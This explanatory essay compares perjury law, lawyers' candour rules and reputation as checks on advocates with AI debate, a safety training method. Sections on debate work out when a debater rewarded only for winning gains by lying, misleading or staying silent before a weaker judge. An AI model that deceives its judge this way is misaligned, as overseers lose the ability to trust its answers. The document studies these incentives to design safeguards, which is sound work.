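# Sanctions, professional discipline and reputation as checks on advocates' honesty, and whether AI debaters face any equivalent

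## Courtroom roles, AI debate and when a lie pays

Courts in the United States and England settle disputes by letting each side put its own case. Most of the people who speak in a trial want one side to win, so the court gets much of its information from people with a reason to slant it. But prosecutors can charge a lying witness with perjury, and a lawyer who deceives a judge risks a fine or the loss of the licence to practise. Judges may also trust a lawyer less in later cases if that lawyer has misled them before.

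Since 2018, researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems reliable and under control, have studied AI debate, a training method that resembles a trial. Two AI models argue against each other, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The models have no licence or career to lose. Whether anything restrains them as much as the threat of disbarment restrains lawyers depends on how their developers set up the reward and on how well that threat works.

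### The people in the courtroom

The parties are the people or organizations in dispute. In a civil case a plaintiff sues a defendant, and in a criminal case the government prosecutes the accused. *Federal Courts and What They Do*, a Federal Judicial Center pamphlet for courthouse visitors, gives the example of a civil case over whether Bill Jones ran a red light before his car hit John Smith's. Jones maintains that the light was green.

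Each party usually has a lawyer who acts as its advocate, arguing its case to the court. Witnesses testify about the disputed facts. The side that calls a witness questions her first, then the other side cross-examines her, looking for gaps and contradictions. A jury decides what happened, unless the parties leave that to the judge in a "bench trial". In both kinds of trial, the judge rules on the law and on which evidence the court may hear. Here, "verdict" means the decision on who wins, whether a judge or a jury makes it. American courts have traditionally treated this contest as the best route to the truth. But by the Federal Judicial Center's count, more than nine in ten federal civil cases end without a trial and about eight in ten criminal defendants plead guilty, so many claims are never tested by cross-examination before a jury.

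Only witnesses swear to the truth of what they are about to say. Rule 603 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Oath or Affirmation to Testify Truthfully*, requires witnesses to swear or affirm before testifying that they will tell the truth, in a form meant to impress that duty on their conscience. Parties take this oath only if they testify. Jurors and judges also swear oaths, but theirs concern how they will decide. Advocates take no oath before an opening statement or a closing argument. In the Ninth Circuit's *What is Not Evidence*, a model instruction for federal trials in the western states, the judge tells jurors that "the lawyers are not witnesses" and that they should rely on their own memory if they remember the facts differently from how a lawyer has stated them.

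Lawyers do swear an oath, but only once, when they join the profession, which may be decades before the argument in question. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Oath of office*, new lawyers promise to "do no falsehood, nor consent to the doing of any in court". *Oaths of Admission for All 50 States*, by the judge Margaret Robb, shows that the wording varies a good deal between states. Florida's lawyers promise never to mislead a judge or jury "by any artifice or false statement of fact or law". Connecticut's also promise to inform the court of any dishonesty they know of. California's promise to support the federal and state constitutions and discharge their duties faithfully, but their oath doesn't mention truth.

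### Two models and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) because they were worried about questions too hard for people to judge. People can train a model by rewarding good answers only if they can recognize them, and a strong enough model will eventually work on problems where nobody can. In debate, a second model points out flaws in the first model's answer.

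In the protocol, both models see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". Training adjusts each model to maximize its own chance of winning. The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss. After training, users can skip the debate and take a model's opening answer.

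Irving and colleagues illustrate AI debate with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge only has to assess the last point in dispute, not every possible destination. The method relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

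Their one machine experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole picture, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the players revealed. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players took turns picking the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest player won only 74.4%. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, which is very different from language models arguing in English, but the drop does show how much it helps to make a liar commit to one claim.

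An AI debater argues like an advocate and also supplies facts, as a witness does. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, compares the models to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. Jurors hear the testimony themselves and can check a lawyer's summary against it, but the judge of an AI debate may have little besides the debaters' own words. Irving and colleagues offer a partial remedy similar to a court exhibit. Debaters can reveal small pieces of the source material, such as part of a web page, and the rules require those pieces to be genuine.

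A second difference favours AI debaters. A lawyer argues the client's side, but in the 2018 design the debaters choose their own answers and may both defend the true one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters often assign the answers instead. Irving and colleagues themselves gave one player the truth and the other a falsehood to see which would win.

In this design, the debater's reward depends only on whether the judge sided with it. This verdict-only reward is the simplest case for working out when dishonesty benefits a debater, but that first requires distinguishing between kinds of dishonesty.

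### Four kinds of dishonesty

Suppose that the light was in fact red when Jones drove through it, and that Jones knows this.

- **A false statement.** Jones testifies that the light was green as he crossed.
- **A true but misleading statement.** Jones testifies that the light was green when he turned into the street. So it was, but it changed before he reached the crossing.
- **A silence.** Jones's lawyer knows of a passer-by who saw the light turn red. Smith's side has not found her, and the lawyer does not mention her.
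- **An argument the speaker does not believe.** The lawyer, privately sure that the light was red, tells the jury that Smith's only witness stood too far away to be certain.

The four differ most in how an opponent could catch them. A photograph of the crossing could contradict the false statement but not the misleading one. To expose that, Smith's lawyer would have to ask the follow-up question that brings out the rest of the facts. Smith's side could expose the silence only by finding the passer-by itself. The unbelieved argument is almost impossible to expose, since the witness may really have stood too far away and the lawyer misrepresents only their own belief. Many lawyers' oaths allow such arguments. Lawyers in Florida and Michigan promise to raise only defences they believe "honestly debatable", which requires much less than believing the defence.

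False statements can also be hard to expose. The economists Cooter and Emons (2000), in *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts*, distinguish what a witness reports from how certain the witness claims to be. In their model, a court may later learn whether a traffic light was red, but it gets no independent information about how good a view the witness had. It would therefore be very hard to show that a witness who swore to be certain had lied and was only guessing.

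AI debaters can be dishonest in all four ways. The liar in the digit game opened with a false statement by naming the wrong digit. After that, it could mislead only by choosing which real pixels to show, and it won about one game in nine this way. The fourth kind requires some stand-in for a model's "belief", which an experimenter supplies by deliberately assigning the model the wrong answer.

### The arithmetic of a lie

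Take an advocate who is deciding whether to tell one lie in one case. Winning is worth V to the advocate. For a lawyer V might be a fee or a promotion, and for an AI debater it is the reward for a win. Everything else is measured against arguing the same case honestly:

- g is the rise in the chance of winning if the lie goes unexposed.
- h is the fall in that chance if the lie comes out in time, since a judge or jury that catches one falsehood may doubt the rest.
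- e is the chance of exposure, which always means discovery during the trial or debate, early enough to affect the verdict.
- d is the chance of later discovery, after the verdict, for a lie that got through the trial.
- S is the formal penalty, such as a fine, a suspension or a prison term.
- R is the cost of lost reputation, in later cases where people trust the advocate less.

S and R together make up the outside penalty, the cost of dishonesty that does not come through the verdict in the case at hand. The lie pays if

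V[(1 − e)g − eh] > [e + (1 − e)d](S + R)

The left side is the liar's net gain from the lie's effect on the verdict, since the lie helps if it stays hidden and hurts if it doesn't. The right side is the chance that somebody discovers the lie at any point, multiplied by the resulting harm to the liar.

With the purely illustrative values V = 100, g = 0.3, h = 0.4, e = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the lie stays hidden through the trial 70% of the time and then adds 0.3 to the chance of winning, for an average gain of 0.21. The other 30% of the time it comes out and lowers the chance of winning by 0.4, for an average loss of 0.12. The net gain through the verdict is 0.09 × 100, or 9. The chance that someone discovers the lie at some point is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. Honesty is therefore the better bet only if the outside penalty exceeds 9 / 0.37, or about 24, which is roughly a quarter of what the case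 is worth.

A debater rewarded only for the verdict faces no outside penalty, so the right side is zero. The lie is then worth telling unless exposure alone makes it a losing move, which happens when e is greater than g/(g + h). With these numbers, that threshold is 3/7, or about 43%. It no longer matters whether the truth emerges the day after the verdict or never.

The size of the penalty needed is very sensitive to the chance of exposure, because a lower chance makes the lie more profitable and the penalty less likely at the same time. With the other numbers held fixed:

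| Chance of exposure (e) | Gain through the verdict | Chance of any discovery | Outside penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 10% | 300 |
| 10% | 23 | 19% | about 121 |
| 30% | 9 | 37% | about 24 |
| 40% | 2 | 46% | about 4 |
| 50% | −5 | 55% | none |

Silence or a misleading truth probably belongs near the top of this table, and a plain falsehood about a well-photographed crossing near the bottom. The penalty must also grow in proportion to V, because a fine that deters a lie in a small claim may not deter one in a case worth a hundred times as much.

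Economists have long used this reasoning. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) assumes that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit, after allowing for the chance and size of punishment, exceeds what the person could get from spending the time on something else. In Becker's formula, a convicted offender suffers the punishment but keeps the proceeds. Exposure in court is harsher because it also threatens what the liar stood to gain, so a trial can deter some lies even without an outside penalty.

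Cooter and Emons applied similar logic to witnesses. Telling the truth becomes the better choice when the expected sanction, meaning its probability times its size, at least equals the gain from slanted testimony. In their worked example, truthful testimony is worth 5 to a witness, a hesitant falsehood 7 and a confident one 17, and the evidence has a 2/3 chance of contradicting either falsehood. A sanction of 3 for the hesitant falsehood gives an expected sanction of 2, which cancels its advantage over the truth. The sanction for a mistake should rise with the certainty the witness claims, and they set it at 33 for the confident falsehood, an expected sanction of 22.

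The inequality treats a 10% chance of losing 300 as equal to a certain loss of 30, while Becker allowed for people who like or dislike risk. S has to be an average over all discovered lies, including those that nobody pursues. The inequality assumes that a later discovery leaves the verdict standing, although courts sometimes reopen a judgment won by fraud. It also has no term for conscience. Irving and colleagues thought that humans may be intrinsically inclined to tell the truth in ways that AI models would not be. If so, the formula would overstate how often people lie and might fit a trained debater better.

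The strength of the honest case also matters, because h can never exceed the chance of winning honestly. The numbers above make sense only if that chance lies between 40% and 70%. If it is 10%, h is at most 0.1, and with the other values unchanged the lie gains 18 through the verdict. Deterring it then takes an outside penalty of about 49 or, without one, an exposure chance above 75%. Irving and colleagues saw the same danger in debate. A Go player who is behind starts a large, risky fight because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one, and a losing debater might lie for the same reason. They suggested letting the judge award a score anywhere between −1 and 1, so that a gamble that worsens the expected result would hurt even the losing side. They also suggested telling the judge to punish any misleading statement that the other debater exposes, which amounts to raising h.

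## Perjury: what the crime covers and how rarely it is charged

A witness who lies in court can commit perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under American federal law and up to seven in England. The formal penalty, S in the inequality above, is therefore very large for anyone convicted. But the crime is narrow and doesn't cover most of what lawyers tell a court. It is also rarely charged: in the year to September 2025, American federal prosecutors charged only ten people with perjury as their main offence.

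### What prosecutors must prove

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993) sets out the usual American definition. A witness under oath commits perjury by giving false testimony on a material matter willfully, "rather than as a result of confusion, mistake, or faulty memory". This definition has four elements to prove. The case of Jones, who drove through a red light and testified that it was green, illustrates them.

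To have committed perjury, Jones must have been under oath. A written statement that he signed "under penalty of perjury" would also count, but a lie told to Smith in the corridor would not. His testimony must have been false and material, meaning capable of influencing the decision, even if the jury didn't believe it. A lie about the light is material, but a lie about his breakfast normally isn't. Finally, Jones must have known that he was lying. If he honestly remembers a green light, he has committed no crime. This last element is often the hardest to prove, because a photograph of the crossing can show that the light was red but not what Jones remembers.

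Two federal statutes cover such lies, both in Title 18 of the United States Code. Section 1621 is the older and more general. Congress added section 1623 in 1970 for federal courts and grand juries, the panels that decide whether to bring serious charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, calls perjury cases "difficult prosecutions" and explains that the newer statute removed some of the problems of proof. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) compares the two:

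| | Section 1621 | Section 1623 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Any federal proceeding where the law authorizes an oath | Federal courts, grand juries and related proceedings such as depositions |
| State of mind | Willful | Knowing |
| Proof that the statement was false | Two witnesses, or one witness and corroborating evidence | No set number of witnesses |
| Two contradictory sworn statements | Prosecutors must still prove that the charged statement was false | Enough, if one of them must be false |
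| Taking the lie back | No defence | A defence in some cases |

Under the two-witness rule, a court could not convict Jones if the only evidence against his account was Smith's word. Section 1623 drops that rule. It also means that if Jones swore before trial that the light was red and then at trial that it was green, prosecutors need only show that the statements cannot both be true, not which one was the lie. Jones can still defend himself by showing that he believed each statement when he made it.

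Courts disagree about when taking back a lie protects a witness. Section 1623 protects a witness who admits the lie during the same proceeding if it has not yet substantially affected the proceeding "or" it is not yet obvious that the lie will be exposed. Despite the "or", most federal appeals courts require both conditions. On their reading, a witness who confesses once the other side has proof of the lie is not protected, even if the lie has not substantially affected the proceeding. At least one appeals court has accepted either condition alone.

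England's *Perjury Act 1911* applies to a sworn witness or interpreter who wilfully makes a material statement in a judicial proceeding, knowing it to be false or not believing it to be true. Section 13 keeps a form of the two-witness rule, under which no one can be convicted solely on one witness's evidence that a statement was false. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for English prosecutors, *Public Justice Offences incorporating the Charging Standard*, a letter in which the defendant contradicted the sworn evidence is enough if a single witness supports it. Under the guidance, perjury is serious even in minor cases, such as when a passenger falsely testifies that the driver did not jump a red light.

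A lawyer who persuades a witness to lie under oath commits a separate offence under American federal law, subornation of perjury (section 1622), which carries up to five years in prison, as perjury does. The witness must commit perjury, and the lawyer must know that the testimony is false. The Congressional Research Service cites the case of Daum, a defence lawyer who told a man to perjure himself by claiming to have taken some photographs. An appeals court held that, given Daum's experience, this was enough to show that he meant the man to break the law. A lawyer who learns only afterwards that a client has lied has not committed subornation, but professional rules govern what the lawyer must then do.

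### A true answer about Swiss banks

Samuel Bronston owned a film company that in 1962 had 37 bank accounts in five countries. The company later sought an arrangement with its creditors, and in 1966 a lawyer for one of them questioned Bronston under oath about its assets. The lawyer asked whether Bronston had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he answered, "No, sir." The lawyer then asked, "Have you ever?" Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

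Both answers were true. Bronston had no Swiss account when he testified, and the company had once had the Zurich account. But he had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, where he made deposits and drew checks totalling more than $180,000. The lawyer went on to ask about accounts in other people's names and never returned to Bronston's own. Prosecutors charged Bronston with perjury for implying that he had never had a personal account. A jury convicted him and an appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in *Bronston v. United States* (1973).

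Chief Justice Burger's opinion began with the wording of section 1621, which punishes a witness who states something he does not believe. Bronston had only implied something he did not believe. Burger argued that Congress had no reason to want a criminal prosecution where one more question would have brought out the truth. In his view, the lawyer was responsible for noticing that the answer did not fit the question and asking again.

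Burger was also worried about honest witnesses, who often give answers that miss the point under the strain of questioning because they misunderstand or are overcautious. If juries could convict on an "intent to mislead", witnesses might be held responsible for a lawyer's badly framed questions, and some would avoid testifying.

He supported this by quoting Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French philosopher, on why France punished perjury with death and England only with the pillory. Montesquieu wrote that an accused person in France could not call witnesses, so a false witness was more dangerous there than in England, where both sides could call witnesses. This fits the earlier table, where a higher chance of exposure called for a smaller penalty.

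The weak point in Burger's argument is that the creditor's lawyer did not ask again. Burger himself suggested in a footnote why a lawyer might not. Competent witnesses rarely give irrelevant answers, so a listener assumes the remark about Zurich has a point and may hear it as a denial. An evasive answer that sounds natural can therefore be the hardest to catch. Under the decision, the side that was misled bears the consequences of a missed follow-up question.

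Some evasive answers can still be perjury. The trial judge had given the jury the example of someone who entered a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, answered five. Burger doubted that this was even "technically true", because the truth of an answer depends on the question. The Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts have also been reluctant to read the decision broadly. A witness who understood a question with two possible meanings and lied can still be convicted unless the question was "fundamentally ambiguous", and some courts have concluded that no one can define precisely when a question meets that standard.

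Suppose Smith's lawyer asks what colour the light was as Jones crossed. If Jones replies that it was green when he turned into the street, *Bronston* probably protects him, but it does not if he simply replies "green". If nobody asks about the light, Jones does not commit perjury by leaving it out.

### What advocates can tell a judge

Burger contrasted testimony with fraud. The law punishes a fraudster who creates a false impression with literally true statements, because the fraudster chooses what to disclose and how to arrange it. In court, the questioner largely controls what a witness discloses. A closing argument is more like fraud in this respect, since the advocate chooses every sentence and faces no cross-examination. But perjury law does not cover closing arguments, because they are unsworn.

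Section 1001, another federal offence, does not require an oath. It makes it a crime to tell a material lie knowingly and willfully in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, and it too usually carries up to five years. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that it did not apply to statements made to the courts. Congress extended it to the judicial branch the following year, but section 1001(b) exempts what parties and their lawyers submit to a judge in judicial proceedings. If Jones's lawyer knows of the passer-by who saw the light turn red but tells the judge that there were no other witnesses, the lawyer has lied about a material point but has committed neither perjury nor an offence under section 1001. If Jones were under federal investigation and told the same lie to an FBI agent, he could be committing a crime.

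According to the Congressional Research Service, the exemption covers false statements to the court even when they cause government agencies to spend effort on them. One appeals court applied it to a defendant who falsely claimed on a form to be too poor to pay for a lawyer, though the court pointed out that the perjury statutes might still apply. The exemption does not generally cover lies to a probation officer. It also does not rule out every other charge, and the Department of Justice notes that obstruction of justice can cover false statements to the judiciary. For an advocate's ordinary unsworn falsehoods, though, the penalties that matter come mostly from judges and licensing authorities.

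### How many people prosecutors charge

The federal courts count defendants by the most serious offence charged. The long series in the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Criminal Defendants Filed, by Offense* shows a steep fall in perjury cases:

| Year to September | Perjury defendants | All federal defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 110 | 63,986 |
| 2005 | 73 | 91,632 |
| 2010 | 34 | 99,939 |
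| 2015 | 23 | 79,834 |
| 2020 | 19 | 73,740 |
| 2025 | 10 | 79,029 |

The courts revised their offence categories in 2005, so the 1995 figure may not be strictly comparable, but the number of perjury defendants has fallen by more than four-fifths since 2005. The annual figures in the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Commenced (Excluding Transfers), by Offense* show that 2025 was not unusual, with 16 perjury defendants in 2021, 11 in each of the next two years and 8 in 2024. In 2025 perjury accounted for about one federal defendant in 7,900. That year prosecutors charged 325 people mainly with false statements and 187 mainly with obstruction of justice.

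The few perjury cases that prosecutors bring are strong. The U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Disposed of, by Type of Disposition and Offense* lists 14 perjury defendants whose cases ended in the year to September 2025. Thirteen pleaded guilty, the court dismissed the case against the other, and none went to trial.

More recent figures come from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains case records from the Justice Department. TRAC's *Perjury generally* shows 2 prosecutions and 8 convictions under section 1621 in fiscal 2026, from October 2025 through May 2026. For section 1623, TRAC's *False declarations before grand jury or court* shows 2 prosecutions and 2 convictions in the same fiscal year, through March. Convictions can outnumber prosecutions because many come from cases that began in earlier years.

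TRAC probably counts each defendant once, under the lead charge. It doesn't state this rule beside these figures, but it ranks offences that way in its monthly bulletins, such as *Prosecutions for June 2026*. If the rule applies here, someone charged with a large fraud and with lying about it to a grand jury would appear only under fraud. The courts' own figures have the same gap, so more people face perjury charges than either source shows, though nobody can tell from them how many more. Both sources also leave out the state courts, where most American trials take place.

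British figures are also low. In England and Wales, the Sentencing Council's *Number of adult offenders sentenced for perverting the courts of justice offences* records between 0 and 15 adults sentenced for perjury each year from 2010 to 2020. In 2019, 4 adults were sentenced for perjury and 576 for perverting the course of justice, a broader offence that includes giving police a false name or destroying evidence. A relatively large share of perjury cases came from the family courts, where Raab (2017), in *Family Courts*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, counted 16 people prosecuted in 2016. The Scottish Government's *Statistics for perjury charges* shows 8 people prosecuted with perjury or subornation as the main charge in the five years to 2019–20. Courts convicted six and imprisoned two.

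An older English series, which also counts related offences such as lying to obtain a passport, is much higher. Michael (1997), another minister's parliamentary answer, gives 232 prosecutions and 193 convictions for 1995. Because of the broader count, these figures do not show that English prosecutors once pursued that many lying witnesses. The longest prison term for perjury since 1979 was five years, and the maximum is seven.

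There is good reason to think that witnesses lie more often than these totals suggest. The National Registry of Exonerations, a database of Americans cleared after a conviction, lists perjury or a false accusation as a factor in more than half of its cases. Some of those accusers lied only to the police and not under oath, and exonerations are by definition cases that went wrong, so the proportion in ordinary trials must be lower. The Mollen Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York City police, reported in 1994 that falsification around arrests was common enough in some precincts to have its own name, "testilying". That finding is limited to certain precincts at that time and gives no rate for police witnesses in general.

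Even if witnesses rarely lied, most perjury would go unpunished. In the year to September 2025, 1,555 federal criminal defendants went to trial. If a witness lied in only one in twenty of those trials, there would be about 78 perjuries, nearly eight times the number of people charged with perjury. Civil trials, depositions, grand juries and sworn documents would add many more.

### Why charges are rare

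Perjury is rarely charged partly because it is hard to prove. When two parties contradict each other under oath, the jury may only narrowly prefer one account, and its verdict doesn't prove beyond reasonable doubt that the losing party knowingly lied. Prosecutors need a clear question, a clear answer and evidence of what the witness believed, but lawyers in the original trial may not have asked their questions with a later prosecution in mind. Easier charges may also be available. The Congressional Research Service suggests that prosecutors seldom use the subornation statute because they can charge obstruction instead, which doesn't require the witness to have actually lied.

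Prosecutors may decide against a perjury charge even when the evidence is good. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, the public interest probably does not require a charge if a defendant lied but was convicted anyway, and a perjury conviction is unlikely to add much to the sentence. An acquittal for perjury could also cast doubt on the original conviction. If the lie helped the defendant win an acquittal, a charge may be appropriate, but it must not look like an attempt to get round that verdict. A defence witness who lied for a defendant who was convicted will not usually face prosecution without clear evidence that the two colluded.

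The guidance is stricter about prosecution witnesses whose lies appear to have caused a wrongful conviction. They should be charged unless the circumstances are exceptional. It is more lenient towards prosecution witnesses who lied to protect themselves without intending to pervert justice. A practical difficulty is that the authority deciding whether to charge a prosecution witness may be the one that relied on the testimony, and if the witness is a police officer, it may need to rely on that officer again.

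Restraint in charging perjury is partly deliberate. Burger quoted a nineteenth-century writer on evidence who thought that protecting witnesses from threats of prosecution mattered more than punishing every perjurer. On that view, cross-examination should deal with most lies, and only those that prosecutors can clearly prove should be punished.

Rare charging lowers S, the average outside penalty per discovered lie. Suppose a perjury conviction carries a penalty equal to ten times the value of the case, or 1,000 in the earlier example, and one discovered lie in a hundred leads to a conviction. S is then only 10. Deterring the lie required an outside penalty of about 24, so lost reputation would have to add about 14. Witnesses may well fear prosecution more than these odds justify, a question for the experiments on oaths and penalties.

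### A longer sentence without a perjury charge

Criminal defendants can also be punished for lying without a separate prosecution. Five government witnesses testified that Sharon Dunnigan was dealing cocaine in West Virginia in 1988. She was the only witness in her own defence and denied everything, including ever having sold crack cocaine to Edward Dickerson. The prosecution then called Dickerson, who testified that he had bought crack from her while the authorities monitored the sale. The jury convicted her.

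Federal judges start from sentencing guidelines that assign each offence a level and add two levels if the defendant willfully obstructs justice. The judge found that Dunnigan had lied on material matters, raised her level from 22 to 24 and sentenced her to 51 months. An appeals court struck down the increase because it feared that every defendant who testified and was convicted would receive one, which would deter people from testifying in their own defence.

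The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the right to testify does not include a right to lie. But it held that the sentence increase must not be automatic, since a convicted defendant may have been mistaken, or may have told the truth about acting in self-defence and failed to persuade the jury. If the defendant objects, the judge must find that every element of perjury was present. That finding was easy to support in Dunnigan's case because many witnesses had contradicted her on facts she could not have been mistaken about.

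Increasing a sentence for perjury is much simpler than prosecuting it. The judge has already heard the evidence and, as the Congressional Research Service explains, need only find that perjury was more likely than not. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases Sentencing Issues* tells prosecutors to ask for the increase when perjury occurs at trial. For a first offender at offense level 15, the two-level increase raises the range from 18–24 months to 24–30 months, while at the highest levels it can add as much as 68 months. Counts of perjury cases leave out these increases, so they understate how often federal courts punish false testimony.

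In *Dunnigan* the Court reasoned that the increase deters false testimony much as a separate prosecution would. But it applies only if the jury convicts. A defendant whose lie wins an acquittal has no sentence to lengthen, so punishing the lie would take a separate perjury charge, which is rare. The increase also doesn't cover false testimony by other witnesses or in civil cases.

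## What lawyers owe the court and what they may leave unsaid

Professional rules cover much of what perjury law leaves out, including lawyers' unsworn arguments. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and each state adopts its own version. Rule 3.3 sets out the duty of candor, which forbids lawyers to deceive the court and sometimes requires them to correct false statements or disclose information. Judges and licensing authorities punish breaches. The rule is strict about statements a lawyer knows to be false, but much more lenient about silence and doubtful evidence.

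### Rule 3.3, clause by clause

The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Candor toward the tribunal* sets out Nebraska's version of the rule, with the official comments. Clause (a)(1) forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to the court. Jones's lawyer would break this rule by denying that the passer-by exists, a lie that neither perjury law nor section 1001 covers. Lawyers must also correct their own earlier false statements, but only material ones. A lawyer who states a fact on her own authority, as in an affidavit, must know it is true or believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry. She usually doesn't need personal knowledge of the facts in court papers that present the client's version of events.

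Clause (a)(2) requires lawyers to cite any statute or ruling they know of from the controlling jurisdiction that directly contradicts their client's position, if the opposing lawyer has not cited it. Suppose the highest court in Jones's state has ruled that running a red light is always negligent. If Smith's lawyer misses the ruling, Jones's lawyer must mention it, though she can then argue that it does not fit the facts. She need not mention a similar ruling from a neighboring state.

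Clause (a)(3) forbids lawyers to offer evidence that they know to be false, whatever the client wants. *Lawyers' Duty of Candor and the Problem of False Testimony* explains that offering the evidence breaks the rule even if the lawyer had no part in fabricating it. Lawyers who learn only afterwards that a client or a witness they called gave false evidence on a material point must take "reasonable remedial measures". According to the comments, the lawyer should first urge the client in private to correct the evidence. If the client refuses, the lawyer may have to withdraw. If the judge does not permit withdrawal, or withdrawal would leave the false evidence in place, the lawyer must tell the judge. The judge may then inform the jury, order a mistrial or do nothing. This duty raises e, the chance that a lie is exposed, because the client's own lawyer may have to reveal it.

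Clause (b) requires similar action against other crimes and frauds connected with the case, such as bribing a juror or destroying documents. Under clause (c), these duties override the confidentiality lawyers normally owe their clients. According to the comments, a client who refused to correct a lie could otherwise hold the lawyer to secrecy about it. The duties last until an appeals court affirms the final judgment or the time for review runs out. If a lawyer first learns of a client's perjury after that, Rule 3.3 does not require her to report it.

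Clause (d) covers "ex parte" hearings, where only one side is present, as when someone asks for an emergency order before the opponent can respond. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge then depends wholly on one lawyer for the facts. That lawyer must disclose every material fact she knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, including facts that hurt her client. When both sides are present she has no such duty, because the rule's drafters expected the opponent to present the other side.

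Other Model Rules add to these duties. Rule 3.1, as quoted by the online course provider LawShelf, forbids lawyers to bring or defend a case without a basis "that is not frivolous", though criminal defence lawyers may still make the prosecution prove every element of a charge. Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to lie about material facts or law to people outside the court, such as an opposing lawyer in settlement talks. Rule 8.4(c) is the broadest, since it covers any "dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation". Its wording could cover a true statement meant to mislead.

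The English rule is broader than Rule 3.3. Under the Bar Standards Board's *The BSB Handbook*, barristers, the specialist advocates of the English courts, must not "knowingly or recklessly mislead or attempt to mislead the court". This covers true statements that mislead, and barristers can break the rule recklessly without knowing that anything is false. The guidance in the Bar Standards Board's *Code of Conduct* defines recklessness as indifference to the truth. It also requires barristers who discover that they misled the court by accident to correct the error while the case lasts. Stott (2026), in *Latest additions to BSB Handbook (Version 4.9)*, reports that the Board expanded its guidance on disclosure and expert evidence in May 2026. The rule itself did not change.

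### Adverse law and adverse facts

Jones's lawyer must reveal the ruling that could lose him the case, but she can usually say nothing about the passer-by, who could do just as much damage. Under the comments to Rule 3.3, legal argument is a discussion meant to establish which law applies, while each party presents its own facts. Smith's side can still try to find the passer-by. Before a civil trial, it can send Jones written questions asking who saw the crossing, and he must answer truthfully. The comments also state that silence is sometimes equivalent to a false statement, but they don't specify when.

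Lawyers may also argue claims they do not believe. In England they may have little choice. A statement of barristers' duties in vLex's *Professional Conduct* says they must accept clients however undeserving, though they must not knowingly misstate the facts for a client. If advocates could argue only what they believed, an unpopular client might find no one to argue their case in court.

American prosecutors have less freedom than other advocates. They must give the defence any material evidence that favours the accused, and they are supposed to seek a just result, not simply a conviction. Justice White contrasted their role with that of defence lawyers in *United States v. Wade* (1967), where the U.S. Supreme Court decided that indicted suspects have a right to a lawyer at a police line-up. White disagreed, partly because he thought defence lawyers would make identifications less reliable.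 At trial, he wrote, a defence lawyer who can confuse a prosecution witness, "even a truthful one", will normally do so.

White quoted a survey of trial handbooks, one of which describes how rapid questioning can ruin the testimony of an honest but over-cautious witness. He accepted such tactics because the interest in not convicting the innocent allows the defence to put the prosecution's case "in the worst possible light". He said there were limits but did not specify them. His opinion was a partial dissent, so it describes accepted practice rather than setting a rule.

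### The client who intends to lie

In 1966 the law professor Monroe Freedman argued that a defence lawyer should sometimes question a client in court knowing that the client will lie. After he presented his views in a lecture, three federal judges started disbarment proceedings against him. One was Warren Burger, the future Chief Justice who later wrote the *Bronston* opinion. Freedman recalls in *Getting Honest About Client Perjury* (2008) that the charges failed after four months of hearings and deliberations. By then he had published the lecture as an article in the Michigan Law Review (1966), in which he argued that defence lawyers may discredit a truthful witness, call a witness who will commit perjury, and give legal advice that could tempt a client to lie.

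Freedman later called this a "trilemma", because lawyers must find out everything that could help the client, keep it confidential and be candid with the court. If a client reveals a plan to lie, the lawyer cannot both keep the secret and warn the judge. Freedman thought criminal defence lawyers should give up candour in that conflict. The lawyer would first try to talk the client out of lying, and could withdraw if withdrawing would not harm the client. If the client still planned to lie and the lawyer had not withdrawn, the lawyer would question the client normally and could rely on the false testimony in the closing argument, but could not rehearse it with the client.

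Freedman feared that clients would hide useful facts from a lawyer who might report them. He also expected some lawyers to avoid asking questions whose answers they might have to report. He thought that keeping lawyers ignorant might even lead to more perjury, because a lawyer who knows about a planned lie can try to prevent it.

Gillers, in *Monroe Freedman's Solution to the Criminal Defense Lawyer's Trilemma Is Wrong* (2006), finds the limits of this proposal hard to defend. Freedman apparently would not let a lawyer submit a forged document, although a client planning a forgery has the same reason to keep the lawyer ignorant as one planning perjury. Freedman would also allow perjury to save a client from a $250 fine but not to help a parent keep parental rights in a civil case. Gillers thinks clients already understand that lawyers cannot help them break the law. He would discipline lawyers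 who deliberately stay ignorant, and he considers it "akin to blackmail" to argue that courts must allow perjury to get lawyers to do their job.

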